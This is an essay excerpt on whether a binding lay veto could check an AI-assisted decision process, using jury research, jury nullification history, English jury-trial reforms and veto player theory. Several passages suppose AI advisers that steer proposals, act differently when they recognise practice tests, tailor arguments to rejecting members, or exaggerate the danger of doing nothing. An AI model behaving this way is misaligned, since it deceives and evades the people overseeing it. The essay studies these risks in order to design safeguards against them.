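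Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and their independence are in tension. This creates a difficulty for the unassisted body, because the obvious way to make its members more competent is to let the assisted process explain the proposal to them at length, and that explanation would also pass on the assisted process's mistakes.

Accuracy may also fall on unfamiliar questions, because people have some experience of taxes and prisons but none of dividing galaxies. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have directly measured how well a lay body would do on such questions.

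The effect on the veto would be large. If the body approved 60% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones, the break-even cost ratio would be about 7.6. If it approved half of each, as a coin toss would, the ratio would be 9.5. The veto would then have no use, because the assisted process approves 9.5 good proposals for every bad one, and anyone with a cost ratio above 9.5 would do better to reject every proposal.

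### Members who vote strategically

The arithmetic assumes that members vote according to what they believe after hearing the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that rational jurors may not do this when conviction requires a unanimous verdict.

When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes to convict. Suppose 12 jurors each have a private impression that is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and one juror leans towards innocence. If the other 11 voted guilty based on their own impressions, the odds of guilt, counting hers, are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. She should therefore ignore her own impression and convict. But the others can reason the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than she assumed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity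 can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

The body should therefore not require all 100 members to approve a proposal. Under a simple majority, a member's vote matters when the others are almost evenly split, so she has much less reason to ignore her own view.

Similar reasoning applies between the two groups, because the body's verdict matters only after the assisted process has approved a proposal. In the worked example without steering, about 90% of the proposals that the assisted process approves are good. Even among those the body judges to be bad, 78.5% are good (0.2375 for good proposals against 0.065 for bad ones). Members who knew this and weighed both errors equally would approve everything that reached them, which would lower total error from 16.1% under honest voting to 7.5%. But members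 who defer because they think steering is rare will also defer when it happens, so the veto will not protect against it.

Coughlan (*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, 2000) replied that real juries can talk before they vote and can end in a mistrial. Either feature can make honest voting rational again. But Feddersen told Chen (*Judging the jury vote*, 2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

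The laboratory evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the working-paper version, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey 2000), reports that unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority rule, contrary to the theory. Strategic voting therefore seems real, but it did not do the damage Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared, at least in small groups with simple evidence.

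The model also fixes the proposals in advance, so it leaves out the bargaining power that, in practice, a veto would give the body over their content. It limits each group to a yes or no, although a rule that weighted judges by their accuracy could do better.

### What a society could measure

Researchers can measure approval rates and correlations when they know the right answers. Li and Hai estimated both from half of their test items and used them to predict the loss from errors on the other half. Their predictions fitted well (R² of 0.967, compared with 0.840 when they assumed independence). They made some of the items by planting a mistake in a correct solution or program.

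A society could do something similar by sending both groups practice proposals with planted flaws, such as a false claim about energy or a clause that contradicts the stated aim. The results would show how well the body catches those flaws but would reveal much less about moral errors, because people would have to agree on what counts as a moral error before planting one. For the same reason, the society could only guess what share of real proposals are bad. It would also have to make its own value judgment about how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection.

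The probability of steering, *s*, is the hardest input to estimate. In the example, the assisted process approves 52.5% of proposals without steering and about 67% when *s* is 30%. But it would also approve about 67% without steering if two thirds of proposals were good. Practice proposals would not settle whether the AI system steers either, because a system that recognised the test might steer only on real proposals.

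Agreement within the AI-assisted process does not show that its decision is sound. *When consensus acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, argues that a captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

The body's rejection rate might help reveal steering. With the example's numbers, the body would reject about 29% of the proposals that the assisted process approved in normal times and 45% under steering. A lasting rise would be a reason to investigate, although it could also mean that the assisted process had become worse without being steered. But a society may face only a handful of irreversible proposals in a decade, far too few to distinguish 29% from 45%, so it would have to decide on the veto before it had a useful estimate of *s*.

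## What juries show about a binding lay veto

The approval rates in the worked example were invented. Some real rates are available from criminal juries, where small groups of untrained people have for centuries been able to block a conclusion that professionals prepared.

### How a jury comes to hold a veto

Before a criminal case reaches a jury, police investigate it, a prosecutor chooses the charge, and a judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear. The judge also explains the law to the jurors, who then decide whether the defendant is guilty. They cannot change the charge, though a judge may let them convict of a lesser offence.

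Jurors give a general verdict, saying "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons. If they had to explain an acquittal, a judge could reject the explanation. The prosecution also cannot appeal against a jury's acquittal. If it could, the jury's power would be closer to a suspensive veto, since the state could try again. England has allowed a few exceptions, such as when there is new and compelling evidence of a very serious crime, or when someone obtained the acquittal by threatening jurors. Nobody may punish jurors for their verdict.

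Together these rules let jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty. American lawyers call this jury nullification, and English lawyers often call it jury equity. Most definitions require jurors to do it knowingly, according to *Nullification at Work?* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003). A jury that misunderstands the law or misreads the evidence has made a mistake rather than nullified the law.

A jury has much less power to convict against the evidence than to acquit against it. The defendant can appeal such a conviction, and an American judge can set it aside.

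### From Bushell's Case to *Sparf*

Jurors' protection from punishment dates from 1670, when a London jury acquitted the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, who had been preaching in Gracechurch Street, of unlawful assembly and disturbing the peace. The court fined the jurors forty marks each for defying its order to convict and sent them to Newgate Prison until they paid. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment and won.

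Chief Justice John Vaughan reasoned that two honest people can hear the same evidence and draw different conclusions, so a judge cannot infer that jurors acted wrongly because he would have decided differently. His argument was about facts and gave jurors no right to ignore the law. But a court that receives a bare "not guilty" cannot tell whether the jurors doubted the evidence or disliked the law, so protecting acquittals based on doubt also protected those based on dislike of the law.

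American colonists inherited the rule. In 1735 a New York jury acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of seditious libel for publishing attacks on the royal governor, and many of the country's founders admired juries for this sort of defiance.

American judges later became less enthusiastic about letting jurors decide the law. In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), two sailors stood trial for murdering a ship's officer. The trial judge told the jurors that they had the "physical power" to convict of manslaughter instead, but that the evidence did not support it and they had to take the law from the court. The Supreme Court approved this instruction. Jurors kept the power to acquit against the law, because the rules that create it stayed in place, but they had no right to decide what the law was.

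In *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), protesters who had ransacked the offices of Dow Chemical wanted the jury told that it could acquit them even if they had broken the law. A federal appeals court refused to require that instruction. Judge Harold Leventhal compared the jury's power to the leeway drivers have with a speed limit. Drivers know they can go a little over 60, but they would go much faster if the sign told them to choose their own speed.

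Voters seem to share some of this caution. In 2002, 78% of South Dakota voters rejected an amendment that would have let defendants argue to the jury that the law itself was wrong.

The compromise is awkward but clever. Jurors who feel strongly enough will discover the power on their own, and the rest will apply the law. It would be hard to copy for a body that works without AI, because the veto would have to be written in the constitution, and members would know from the first day that they could refuse anything.

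### What jurors do when a judge tells them

In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologist Irwin Horowitz had 45 six-person mock juries each judge one of three cases. Some juries got standard instructions, and others heard that they could follow their conscience over the law, with some versions more explicit than others. Juries that heard the most explicit version were more lenient towards a nurse accused of a mercy killing and harsher towards a drunk driver who had killed someone. They also spent less of their discussion on the evidence and more on the defendant's character and their own experiences.

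Horowitz repeated the work in 1988 with 144 mock juries, and this time the defence lawyer sometimes delivered the message. The message again helped the sympathetic defendant and hurt the dangerous one, but its effect weakened when the prosecutor argued against it.

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction is still worrying. Permission to use their conscience made jurors' sympathies count for more, whichever side they favored, rather than making juries more merciful in general. An unassisted body with similar permission might be generous to claimants its members can picture and much less generous to digital minds or people in the distant future.

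### How often juries and judges disagree

The classic evidence on real trials comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). They sent questionnaires to judges across the United States, who reported the jury's verdict in 3,576 criminal trials and said how they would have decided each case without a jury. As percentages of all the trials, the results were:

| | Judge would have acquitted | Judge would have convicted |
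|---|---|---|
| Jury acquitted | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Jury convicted | 2.2% | 62.0% |
| Jury could not agree | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Judge and jury agreed about three quarters of the time. When they reached opposite verdicts, the jury was more lenient in nearly eight cases out of nine. Juries acquitted in about a fifth of the cases in which the judge would have convicted (16.9% of all cases, out of 83.3%). That is below the 29% of approved proposals that the unassisted body rejected in the worked example.

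In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They had 382 usable cases, with questionnaires from 3,626 jurors as well as from judges and lawyers. The judges recorded their preferred verdict before they heard the jury's, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias.

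Almost fifty years after the original trials, judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate as before, and juries were again far more likely to acquit when the judge would convict than to convict when the judge would acquit. This gap appeared mainly when the evidence was moderately strong. When judges thought the prosecution's evidence was weak, they acquitted more often than juries did. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges generally need less proof to convict than juries do.

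The study is limited because it covered only four courts, which cannot represent a country, and the researchers chose them for having enough deadlocked juries to study. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, while the jurors' verdicts had consequences.

Neither study could check which verdicts were right, and a judge and jury who agree may both be mistaken. Disagreement is slightly more informative, because when they reach opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Judges and juries disagreed in about 19% of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, so their error rates must add up to at least that much. The disagreement rate doesn't show how the errors were divided between them.

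The unassisted body's rejection rate therefore would not prove whether the body was redundant or was catching mistakes. Juries do show that a lay body with a binding veto need not use it wildly. Untrained people have mostly agreed with the professionals, in ordinary cases where the professionals were mostly right by their own standards.

### Doubting the facts and refusing the law

A jury that acquits when the judge would have convicted may simply have found a witness less believable than the judge did. Kalven and Zeisel tried to separate this from resistance to the law by asking the judges why they thought the jury had disagreed. By Kalven and Zeisel's weighting, the evidence accounted for a little over half of the disagreements, feelings about the law for just under a third, and sympathy or dislike for the defendant for most of the rest.

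These are judges' guesses about jurors whose discussions they never heard. The categories also overlap. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on their values. On this account, a juror who thinks a law too harsh will rarely acquit a plainly guilty person, but when the evidence is close she will find reasonable doubt, and she may sincerely believe it exists. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines this hypothesis.

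Jurors have occasionally let outsiders watch them deliberate. In 1986 the American broadcaster PBS filmed a Wisconsin jury that openly discussed its objection to applying the law to the defendant and then acquitted him. But Hannaford-Agor and Hans point out that most reports of nullification come from observers speculating about what jurors were thinking.

An unassisted body would face the same mixture. Suppose the 100 vote 58 to 42 to reject the permanent division of space. Some may doubt the assisted process's estimate of how fast probes can travel, while others accept the physics but object to permanent ownership. The assisted process could answer the first group with better evidence, but not the second, whose objection is about what the society should value. The vote count alone would not show which group had decided the matter.

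Published reasons would help, but they create a risk that juries do not face. Once the AI advisers in the assisted process can see exactly which argument failed, they can tailor the next version to the members who rejected it, and it becomes harder to tell whether the proposal itself has improved. Short reasons from the body as a whole, with individual votes kept secret, might be a tolerable compromise.

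### Jurors and expert evidence

Jurors who hear expert witnesses face a milder version of the unassisted body's problem.

Kalven and Zeisel did not think that jurors' misunderstanding of the evidence explained their disagreements with judges. Eisenberg and colleagues likewise found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained disagreement. These findings are only somewhat encouraging, because most felony trials depend on whether to believe a witness, and a judge may be as confused as the jury by technical evidence. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges and reported in 2001 that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable.

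Jurors do worse in experiments, where the researchers know which evidence is bad. Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996) showed mock jurors a trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a man ill. Impressive credentials made jurors believe the expert more when he was hard to follow, but made little difference when he spoke plainly. People who cannot assess an argument apparently assess the person making it. This is often sensible, but it would be of little use against an adviser with an excellent record and a hidden bias.

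Bradley McAuliff and colleagues (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described his own study. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw. Participants rated the study lower if it had no control group, but not if it had a confounding factor or an experimenter who could have influenced the results.

The usual remedy is to call a second expert who explains what is wrong with the first. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008 and found that the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert in general, but no better at telling a sound study from an unsound one.

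That difference matters a great deal for a veto, because a body that was merely more sceptical would approve fewer bad proposals but reject more good ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. Giving the 100 a critic for every proposal is still probably wise, but the critic would need to show them the flaw in a form they can check. If two experts contradicted each other about astrophysics, most people could only guess which one was right.

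### The Fugitive Slave Act and the murder of Emmett Till

The legal scholar Darryl Brown, whose typology Hannaford-Agor and Hans describe, classifies nullification by motive. Jurors may think a law unjust, think a fair law unfair in this instance, or want to deny the state a conviction after serious misconduct. He considers all three compatible with the rule of law, but not acquittals that come from prejudice in favour of the defendant or against the prosecution. But the verdict and its legal force are the same whatever the motive.

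The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a federal crime to help people escape from slavery. Northern juries often refused to convict those who did. After a Boston crowd freed Shadrach Minkins from a courtroom in 1851, prosecutors tried several of his rescuers and convicted none. Verdicts had to be unanimous, so a few determined jurors could prevent a conviction by deadlocking the jury. As early as 1843, the *Southern Quarterly Review* had predicted that twelve jurors in New York would never all agree in a dispute over a slave.

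Juries did not always acquit. In 1859 federal juries in Cleveland convicted two men for helping to rescue John Price, who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky. The Jury Alliance, a British campaign group, claims on its website, *No Juries, No Justice*, that no jury will convict someone under an unjust law, but these convictions show that the claim is false. Despite the acquittals, the Act also remained in force until Congress repealed it in 1864.

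A century later, in September 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took little more than an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of 14. The two men then sold *Look* magazine the story of how they had killed him, but Mississippi could not try them for the murder again.

Hugh Whitaker, who interviewed jurors for a thesis some years later, reported that they had not really doubted the men's guilt. Other jurors maintained that they had believed the defence's claim that the body might not be Till's. Even with a confession in print, it is not perfectly clear whether the jurors refused to apply the law or doubted the facts.

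A deadlocked jury does less lasting damage than a wrongful acquittal, because the state can try the defendant again. In 1964 two all-white juries deadlocked over Byron De La Beckwith, who had shot the civil rights leader Medgar Evers. Mississippi retried him, and a third jury convicted him in 1994.

The Boston jurors used the power properly and the Mississippi jurors abused it, but no rule about the power itself separates them. Both groups put their own moral views above the law, and the abolitionist jurors had better views. Nobody has a reliable count of good and bad refusals over the history of the jury, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one without already knowing which laws deserved to be refused.

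The Mississippi cases do point to one thing a society could control, which is who can be chosen as a juror. Officials kept Black citizens off juries, so nobody from the victims' community had a vote. A lottery among all adult residents would avoid that exclusion. It would still leave out people of later centuries and any digital minds without citizenship, who may be the most affected by proposals about the distant future.

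### The dispute in England

English courts, too, have been uneasy about this power and have avoided telling jurors about it. In March 2023 Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court that was about to try climate protesters and held up a placard to tell jurors that they had an absolute right to acquit according to their conscience. The government's Solicitor General asked the High Court for permission to bring contempt proceedings against her.

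Mr Justice Saini refused in April 2024. He accepted that jury equity was an established principle and did not think Warner had tried to pressure anyone by displaying it on her placard. The new Labour government dropped the appeal that August. English judges still do not tell jurors about the power, so jurors could learn something from the placard that they would not have heard in court.

A larger dispute followed over how many cases should reach a jury. Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026) reports that in November 2025 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, proposed ending jury trial for most criminal cases but keeping it for the most serious, such as murder and rape. The Bill that followed in February 2026 concerned "either-way" offences, the middle band that either magistrates or a Crown Court jury can try. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals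 Bill* (2026), a judge alone would have heard those likely to bring a sentence of three years or less.

The government proposed curbing jury trials because of court delays. At the end of June 2026, 80,829 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, almost double the number in 2020, according to LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials*. Critics blamed the backlog on years of underfunding. In March, 3,236 people, including 22 retired judges, signed a letter against the plan, but MPs backed the Bill at second reading by 304 votes to 203, according to New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026).

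Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and in October his government dropped the general plan for trials by judge alone. It kept judge-only trials for some long and technical fraud cases, although The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) notes that a government-commissioned review rejected that idea. The revised Bill would also let magistrates, who sit without a jury, impose longer sentences.

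Most importantly for the jury's veto, defendants would lose the right to insist on a jury in either-way cases, and magistrates would decide instead. In *Jury trials are still under threat*, the legal reform advocate Fiona Rutherford cites a government estimate that this change and the longer sentences would together move 5,500 jury trials to magistrates' courts. The Commons passed the revised Bill on 13 October, and it had reached report stage in the Lords by 1 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026).

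The Green MP Siân Berry told the Bill committee in April that ending the right to choose a jury would effectively abolish jury equity, the power of juries to refuse to apply a law (Parallel Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2026). That overstates the effect, since juries would still try the most serious crimes and magistrates could still send them other cases. But someone charged with a lesser offence under an unpopular law could no longer demand a jury.

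The loss would fall more heavily on Black defendants. In 2022, 26% of them chose Crown Court trial, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* (2026). The people most inclined to use a lay check may be those who trust the professionals least, which is a reason to be careful about letting the professionals decide when it applies.

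Ministers tried to change which cases go to a jury because juries are slow. They did not propose to let prosecutors appeal against acquittals or to punish jurors. Slowness would expose an unassisted body to the same pressure, especially if the assisted process could produce proposals much faster than 100 people could read them. A new body would also have neither the thousands of lawyers who defended English juries nor the several centuries of public affection for them.

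### What carries over

The rules that protect jurors seem worth copying. Members of an unassisted body should not have to fear losing their jobs or their liberty over a vote, and nobody should be able to overturn a binding veto merely by showing that a better-informed person would have voted differently. Vaughan's argument applies well here, since there is no point in asking the 100 if they must reach the conclusion their advisers would have reached.

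The justification for making an acquittal final carries over much less well. The jury's veto fits Blackstone's maxim because it almost always works towards leniency, unlike the power of Japan's citizen panels, which can force a prosecution. A society can accept many mistaken acquittals because it decided in advance which mistake it would rather make, but it has made no such decision about how to divide the galaxies.

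A jury's mistake also usually affects only one case, because the verdict leaves the law unchanged and another jury hears the next case. Over many trials, lawmakers can notice that juries keep refusing to apply a particular law. In eighteenth-century England, when stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could mean hanging, juries often found that the goods were worth 39. Those verdicts spared individual thieves and also showed Parliament that the penalty was too severe. An unassisted body that sees one irreversible proposal every few years could not give lawmakers such a steady pattern of decisions to learn from, and each of its mistakes would bind everyone.

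A jury can show mercy because there is a defendant to spare. Even in a criminal trial, sparing the defendant can be cruel to someone else, as it was to Emmett Till's mother when a jury acquitted her son's killers. A decision for a whole society affects people on both sides. If the 100 reject a proposal to give digital minds legal protection, they are lenient towards the minds' owners but, if the minds can suffer, harsh towards the minds.

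## Why an added veto favours the status quo

A veto can only block changes, so using it leaves the existing rules in place. If the 100 reject legal protection for digital minds, for example, those minds stay under the current rules. A veto also affects what the assisted process proposes, since drafters who expect a rejection can write something the body will accept.

### Veto players and the winset

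In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a *veto player* as a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis counts each party in a European coalition government as one.

The *winset* is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, because everyone who had to agree before still has to agree. The winset also tends to shrink as the veto players' views move further apart.

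Suppose the society must decide what percentage of the asteroid belt should remain common property. The status quo is 50, and the assisted process's ideal is 80. Everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal and accepts a proposal that is exactly as good as the status quo. The 100 vote by simple majority, so the result depends on their median member, who has about half of the others on each side.

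Without a veto, the assisted process would choose 80. If the median member wants 60, the body accepts anything from 50 to 70, because those outcomes are no further from 60 than the status quo is. The assisted process therefore offers 70. The veto moves the result by ten points even though the body never rejects anything.

Suppose the status quo is 50 and the assisted process wants 80. If the body's median member wants 40, the body accepts only outcomes from 30 to 50. It would veto any move towards 80, so nothing changes. If the median member wants 90, the body prefers 80 to the status quo, and the assisted process gets what it wants.

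The assisted process does well when the body wants 60 because the process has *agenda power*, the power to choose which proposal the others must accept or reject. If the body made the offer, it would propose 60, and the assisted process would still accept because it prefers 60 to 50. Agenda power doesn't help when the body wants 40, because no proposal can pass, whoever makes it.

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) traces the point to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the plebs had become objects of contempt because they could veto but held no executive power. Tsebelis also thinks Congress has more influence over American legislation than the president does, because Congress writes the bills.

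### When a veto changes nothing

A new veto player has no effect if its preferences lie among those of the existing ones. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls this *absorption*. Suppose a change already needs the agreement of groups that want 60 and 80, and the society also gives a veto to a group that wants 70. A group prefers a proposal to the status quo if the group's position is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the groups at 60 and 80 are both on that side, the group at 70 is too, so it never blocks anything they both want. The same reasoning works when a proposal covers several issues at once.

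The body that wants 90 changes nothing only because it happens to want to move in the same direction as the assisted process. If the status quo were 85, it would block a reduction to 80.

Absorption suggests that an unassisted body might be redundant if the assisted process already needs approval from groups with very different views. But the theory assumes that veto players know what they want and what each outcome would bring, so it leaves out steering. Suppose the body and the assisted process would both choose 60. The veto has no effect until steering moves the assisted process's choice to 80, and then it limits the result to 70. So a veto may be worth keeping even if it has never changed a result.

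A stricter voting rule also favours the status quo. If the members' ideals are spread evenly from 40 to 80, a simple majority will accept up to 70, but a two-thirds majority will accept only up to just under 57. A society could create such a threshold by accident. If the constitution requires 51 of the 100 members to consent and 25 miss the vote, the proposal needs 68% of those present. Tsebelis describes the same problem in the European Parliament, where absences sometimes prevented a majority of those voting from amending a law.

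### What the tests found

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the previous one. These governments passed more laws in total, because countries with many veto players passed few significant laws but many minor ones.

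But the sample included only 75 significant laws. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) note in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that when Tsebelis separated the governments by type, the result was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, which would lose their majority if any one party left. A party in a larger coalition may have no real veto, because its partners can pass a law without it. A minority government also needs votes from parties outside the government.

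Later tests gave mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) studied labour market reforms in 20 democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited what ministers could change. Conley and Bekafigo found that veto players had only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann found no effect on whether 17 countries ratified 52 international labour conventions.

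Angelova and colleagues then assembled about 5,600 reform measures from 13 Western European countries over 20 years. They found no support for the theory when they treated all governments alike, but found that ideological distance reduced reform in minimal winning coalitions.

This is a poor record for a theory meant to cover every political system. It does less damage to the prediction about an unassisted body, because the effect appears where a party can actually block a law, and a binding veto would give the 100 that power. They might block more than a coalition partner does, because a panel that meets to judge one proposal has nothing to trade, while parties that govern together for years can trade a concession on pensions for one on schools.

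Until 1987, laws in the European Union usually required unanimity in the Council of Ministers, which gave each member government a veto. The Single European Act removed that veto for many laws by letting governments pass them by a qualified majority. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. The new voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments adopted it because they wanted a single market.

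### Vetocracy

A society has good reason to add vetoes if it likes its present arrangements, and good reason not to if it dislikes them. Tsebelis takes no side. He cites research by Robert Franzese showing that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget habits, so Italy continued to run large deficits and Switzerland small ones.

Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, coined the word *vetocracy* for a system in which so many players can block decisions that nobody can govern effectively. He thinks the United States has this problem and worries that frustrated voters will turn to authoritarian leaders. Tsebelis expects that when a political system cannot change policy, coalition governments will fall sooner, and judges and officials will settle matters that legislators cannot. An unassisted body that blocked most proposals might likewise shift power to officials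 and companies that can act without proposing anything.

Governments may also abolish a body that can block them. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses with an absolute veto, which Denmark and some other democracies abolished. They found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions when the membership of those institutions did not consistently match the government's. The unassisted body would therefore be safest when it agreed with the assisted process, which is also when it would have the least effect.

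### When a rejection does not preserve the present

If a parliament votes down a new labour law, the old one normally stays in force. Tsebelis therefore calls the outcome without a new law the "status quo", although he says "default solution" would be more accurate because that outcome can be much worse than the present.

Technology can change the default without any vote. Suppose companies are about to launch cheap mining probes that copy themselves. If the society adopts no new rule, the companies will seize most of the asteroid belt, and the common share will fall from 50 to 20. The body should compare each proposal with 20, even though the share on the day of the vote is still 50.

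| What the median member wants | Result if the default is 50 | Result if the default is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 |

The body accepts a wider range of proposals when the default is worse. If the median member wants 40, the body will block every increase when the default is 50, but accept anything up to 60 when the default is 20. Real governments show a roughly similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced more reforms when economic conditions were poor, perhaps because doing nothing had become less attractive.

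The body therefore needs a good forecast of the default. If the median member wants 60 and everyone wrongly assumes that the share will stay at 50, the body will reject an offer of 80 and end up with 20, which it likes much less. If everyone instead wrongly expects the share to fall to 20, the body will accept 80, although rejecting the offer would have kept the share at 50, which the body prefers.

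The members would probably have to get that forecast from the assisted process, because AI advice is most useful for predicting the effects of new technology. An AI adviser could promote a proposal by describing it honestly but exaggerating the danger of doing nothing. The 100 might study the proposal for months without noticing the false claim, because it would be about the alternative.

The permanent division of space has the same difficulty. If the body rejects a proposed division, claimants could start racing each other, and nobody can catch a probe that is far enough ahead. The resulting division might be less fair than the one the body rejected.

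### Hanson's objection to a long pause

One response is to stop all irreversible changes while the society thinks, which is roughly what the long reflection requires. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that this would take far more control than its supporters realise. Within a few decades, people's many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, even though nobody approved the total. Preventing such changes for centuries would therefore require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called world government.

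He also doubts that the pause would end. People would get used to a static world in which everyone debated values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. An unassisted body with a binding veto over irreversible proposals could do the same, because a proposal to end the pause would be one of them.

Defenders of a pause reply that it keeps options open. A society that waits a century can still settle the galaxy afterwards, while one that has sent out probes may be unable to recall them. Waiting does put some matter and energy out of reach each year, but that loss seems small compared with the harm of permanently settling the galaxy according to a mistaken view of what is valuable.

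This reply is convincing about the probes but much less so about everything else. Enforcing a general pause could itself have irreversible results, such as a world government that nobody can remove. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* also raises the concern that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. If so, a society might emerge from its pause less able to choose well than when it began.

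A narrower pause avoids most of Hanson's objection, and he accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A government could probably ban launches to other stars without supervising everyone's daily life, because a launch is a distinct event that telescopes and inspectors might detect. Without that supervision, it could not ban gradual changes in how children learn to reason or how much people trust AI advisers. So a veto will preserve the status quo only where someone can enforce it without imposing too great a burden.

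### A sunset date on vetoes

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay on alternatives to a long reflection, asks anyone who wants to pause AI when the pause should end and what it is for. The constitution could require the body to answer too, by making each rejection lapse after, say, ten years. The assisted process could then submit the same proposal to a newly drawn body. If the proposal instead took effect automatically after ten years, the veto would be suspensive.

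A second vote could correct many mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the body rejected 25% of good proposals and 65% of bad ones. If two such bodies judged independently, only about 6% of good proposals would be rejected by both, compared with 42% of bad ones. Real panels from the same society would share many opinions, so the second vote would help less than this, and no number of new panels would correct a prejudice that almost everyone held.

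The assisted process would also have ten years to learn which arguments persuade laypeople. The second body should therefore see the first body's reasons and an account of what has changed since then.

A sunset date is most useful when the default is stable and the society needs time to learn something. It helps little when the default gets worse every month, because the choice may be gone before the second vote.

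### A rule that names the default

Some countries handle this problem in public spending by continuing last year's amounts if the legislature fails to pass a budget. A constitution could similarly specify what follows a rejection by the unassisted body. For the division of space, it might ban launches to other stars until the society adopts a proposal, or allow only temporary leases.

Such a rule would give an adviser less to gain by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing. Members would know that a rejection leads to a ban on launches, but they would still have to judge whether anyone could enforce the ban.

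The effect of a veto depends heavily on who chooses the default. If the assisted process could choose it for each proposal, it could set a terrible default to make the body accept what it proposes. In the asteroid example, a body that wants 60 would accept 80 if the default were 20. If the body could instead choose the default after rejecting a proposal, it would reject 80 and choose 60, so its veto would become a power to legislate. It seems better for the constitution to set defaults for broad classes of questions before anyone knows which proposals will come up.

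A default chosen that early may suit the society poorly by the time the society needs it. A ban on launches might look sensible until astronomers discover a threat that only a distant settlement could survive. Both groups should therefore be able to change the default by agreement, and the default should have an end date.

It also matters who may renew the ban. If both groups have to agree, either can end the ban by refusing to renew it, and the group that minds a race for the galaxies less can demand concessions from the other. If the body can renew the ban alone as often as it likes, Hanson's permanent pause becomes possible again. One compromise would let the body renew the ban alone once, for a fixed period, and require both groups to agree to any later renewal.

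## Vetoes that delay but do not block

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, could once reject almost any bill for good. In 1909 it refused to pass David Lloyd George's "People's Budget". After two general elections in 1910, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced most of its binding veto with a power to delay bills.

### How the Parliament Acts work

UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* (1911), which a second Act amended in 1949, lets the elected House of Commons override the Lords on an ordinary bill in four steps:

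1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends. A session usually lasts about a year.
2. The Lords reject it. Letting it run out of time counts as rejection, and so does insisting on amendments that the Commons refuses.
3. In the next session, the Commons passes the same bill and again sends it to the Lords at least a month before the end. At least a year must separate the Commons' second reading (its debate on the principle of the bill) in the first session from its final vote in the second.
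4. The Lords reject it again. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill meets the conditions, and it goes for royal assent, the monarch's formal approval.

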